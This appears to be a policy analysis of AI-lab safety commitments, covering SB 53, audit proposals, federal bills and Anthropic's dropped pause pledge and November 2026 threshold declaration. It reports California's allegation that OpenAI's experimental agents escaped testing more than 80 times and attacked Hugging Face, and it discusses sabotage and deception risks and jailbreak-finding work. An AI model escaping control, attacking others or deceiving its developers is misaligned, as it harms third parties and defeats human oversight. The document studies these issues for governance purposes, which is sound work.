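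Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, made the same point to Nolan while accusing OpenAI. He said SB 53 requires little of companies, because each can choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Requiring companies to explain changes is still an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues found unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

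A company can also separate its legal duties from its wider promises. Anthropic, for example, keeps a compliance framework for legal purposes alongside its responsible scaling policy. If only the compliance framework counts as the company's framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could not fine Anthropic just for missing a more ambitious goal in the scaling policy. This separation can be useful, because a company that risks a fine for breaking any promise has reason to promise very little. But readers of the scaling policy cannot assume that its promises are legally enforceable.

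### What auditors would need

Karnofsky wanted someone to check that companies ran their evaluations correctly, interpreted the results reasonably and put effective protections in place. Each check requires a different kind of access. To check the evaluations, an auditor needs the model, including a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. To check the interpretation, the auditor needs the full results and the company's internal reasoning for its decision. For the protections, Karnofsky suggested a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards and certifies them only if it fails. He also pointed to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the security needed to protect model weights from different kinds of thieves, which auditors can measure a company's security against.

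Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They argue that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many relevant details confidential. Auditors would therefore need deep, secure access to material that the public never sees. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An audit that relied on the company's good faith would be least reliable when keeping a commitment would cost the company billions.

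SB 53 requires much less than this. A developer must describe how it uses third parties and disclose how much they helped assess a new model, but it need not hire any. It may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided it keeps the full versions for five years. Ziosi and colleagues, who broadly support the law, think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The White House has since moved faster than the states. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its SI Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

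### Suing over misleading assurances

A company that breaks a promise can sometimes be sued under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which experimental AI agents escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies.

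OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The allegations remain unproven. If the state wins, the result could matter more than an SB 53 fine, because the state is asking for a court order that would make OpenAI stop the risky activities. But a company can still avoid this kind of liability by openly withdrawing a promise before it acts differently.

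The case also shows how hard it is to investigate a company without routine access. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53's incident reports would not necessarily have provided the missing information. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and an autonomous cyberattack is one if it causes catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. A less damaging escape qualifies only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

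### Proposals before Congress

In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the US Senate to go beyond company-written frameworks. It wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. It argued that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their commitments.

Three major federal proposals were pending in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

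- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.
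- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive. It would let the government block a model without setting binding federal safety standards in advance.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already included risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An if-then commitment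 is supposed to take effect earlier, when tests first suggest that a dangerous capability is near.

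## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, before it had reached the next level.

### The safeguards Anthropic put in place

ASL-3 mainly concerned people with modest resources and expertise who wanted chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had no proof that its models could help them, but it activated the safeguards because, as Karnofsky later explained, it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

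Karnofsky, who advised on this work, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, then needed help from teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products without making the products slow or expensive, while other staff dealt with customers who complained about false alarms or wanted exemptions. This is an insider's judgement, but it supports the idea that a promise can push a company to act even if no outsider can enforce it.

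The security requirements are a weaker example. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new standard was easier to meet than the one published in March because it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. Karnofsky wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available.

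The classifiers also had a gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report. The classifiers had been running for only about fifteen months by then, so the gap must have opened while the pause commitment was still in force. The commitment could not help because Anthropic did not know its safeguards had lapsed.

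### Why the next levels were harder

Anthropic had deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details as it learned more. But the evidence became harder to interpret, and in announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

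Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Ambiguous evidence was enough to justify precautions within one company, as it had been for ASL-3, but it was a weak basis for asking everyone else to slow down.

Tests of AI research ability had the same problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It still published the sabotage risk report that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

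The safeguards were another difficulty. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in place by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

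As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's statement that its highest security standard, SL5, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. The example is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had never specified that its next level required SL5. Where Anthropic's current policy recommends a RAND standard, that standard is roughly SL4, one level lower.

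### What replaced the commitment

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
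| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near SL4 |
| AI has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not do so |
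| AI automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, explore ambitious security projects, and test models and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor the company's own most privileged staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic itself expects to meet the industry recommendations in the first and third rows. In the other two rows, it promises less than it says safety would require. Its reason is similar to the argument for the escape clause, but it adds that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

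In an appendix of commitments, Anthropic says it aims to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Under the previous policy, as the blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the safeguards applied unless a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended safeguards.

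The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding and grades itself on. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, including those it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. Outside experts must review the reports once models are capable enough, which none were in February.

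None of the later versions brought back the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. By August, the trust had not requested an external review for that month's Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

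### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it. He said Anthropic was correcting flaws in the original design, not responding to high current risk or a sudden loss of hope for regulation.

He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. The goals included preparing and practicing for regulation and building agreement about the risks. He regretted that people had come to see the policy as an ironclad promise.

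He also argued that slowing down alone would probably do harm. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would simply see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A pause while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. It could also weaken the case for a general slowdown, because a company is more credible when it proposes one while in the lead.

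Karnofsky did not rule out a future unilateral pause. He had written privately about circumstances that might call for one, but he doubted he could define them well enough for a commitment. He also thought it better to change the policy early. He expected that if Anthropic waited until the commitment became burdensome and then used its escape clause, nobody would be alarmed and other companies would learn how easily they could drop their own promises.

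In this defence, Karnofsky concedes much of the enforcement objection. He wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause for a significant time because of such a policy. A company that had made the promise just to look good would abandon it when it mattered. He disagrees with the critics mainly about whether a promise to pause is worth preserving.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

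Karnofsky argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, though outsiders have few ways to check this.

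The problem can be written as a condition. A company that looks only to its own interests will declare that it has reached a threshold when

*chance that outsiders expose a false denial × loss if they do > cost of declaring.*

Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion and exposure of a false denial would cost $500 million. If the tests are ambiguous, outsiders might have only a 10 percent chance of showing the denial was wrong. The expected loss from denying is then $50 million, far less than the cost of a pause, so the company will deny. If declaring instead led only to a public report and $40 million of extra safety work, the company would declare. Requiring a longer pause, in the hope of greater safety, makes an honest declaration less likely. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who face many doubtful judgements can resolve each of them in the company's favour.

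Under version 3.0, Anthropic loses less by declaring that it has reached the threshold, which should make its reports more honest. But a declaration no longer leads to the delay that was meant to protect the public. Better verification could preserve both honest reporting and the delay, but in this example it would not be enough alone, because even a false denial that was certain to be exposed would cost the company only $500 million, less than the pause. A regulator would also need to punish false denials heavily, or an independent body would have to decide whether the company had reached the threshold.

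### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, critics replied that Anthropic had allowed people to rely on the commitment. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, as saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to a mast, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the company from state-backed hackers. In an earlier exchange, someone objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear".

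Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had called the lines clear but had never said they would not change. He added that people should now have less confidence in the theory behind RSPs, because it had depended on regulation that had become very unlikely. Habryka thought that a company that keeps experimenting with different commitments has not made a firm one. Another commenter, aysja, thought it misleading to present the change as ordinary revision of a "living document", because people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure.

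Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that people should expect a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He also thought that a year of difficult work on the revision showed that Anthropic could not change its policy at will. The revision was slow, but the people who had to be persuaded were all inside Anthropic's governance system.

Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but thought people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz also preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach. He criticised Anthropic's leaders for blaming a lack of political will after doing little to tell the public how serious the situation was. METR had made intensive advocacy one of the conditions of its escape clause in 2023.

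Karnofsky claimed that his past writing was consistent with the change, because it had always relied on policy action and had generally discussed escape clauses. His Carnegie paper largely supports both points. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky, unlike other Anthropic employees, had described RSPs to him as a weaker kind of commitment.

But the paper also defined an if-then commitment as including the promise that, if needed, "we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and its escape clause was an exception to that promise. Version 3.0 removed the promise itself, so Anthropic's plans for the higher thresholds no longer meet Karnofsky's 2024 definition. He has been consistent about how such policies should lead to regulation, but he has changed his view of what a company should promise in the meantime.

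Mowshowitz expected the decision to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The Future of Life Institute judged in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. They were not necessarily following Anthropic, since Google DeepMind's framework already allowed it in 2025 to take competitors' models into account.

### The new policy in use

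Anthropic has met some of its new goals. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic made that assessment itself, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

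Outside reviewers have been more critical of the Risk Reports. In the first, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism could therefore improve the report, but it could not stop Anthropic from using or selling a model.

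Reviewers have worked on terms that favour the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that when METR reviewed that section of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. METR is also not a complete outsider, because it developed the original idea of RSPs with Karnofsky.

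### The threshold for accelerated research

The new system faced a harder test in November 2026, over the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's policy sets out two ways to reach it. The first is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The observed or expected rate must also be double the fastest rate the company had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

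Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In the example above, that would mean about 76 times instead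 of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. However, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

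On the same day, METR published a broader assessment, based on unusually deep access to Anthropic's data and staff. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

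METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

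Zinner traces how Anthropic changed its position across three versions of the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not recognise a large speed-up in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

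Under the old policy, a similar finding of "dramatic acceleration" would have required a pause or slowdown unless Anthropic had the necessary safeguards. Under the new one, it called for the measures in the last row of the table, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. If Karnofsky's argument is right, a company will admit more when the admission has milder consequences for it. The declaration fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic had other reasons to be candid. METR had just published its findings, and a company selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors.

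According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow AI development. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.
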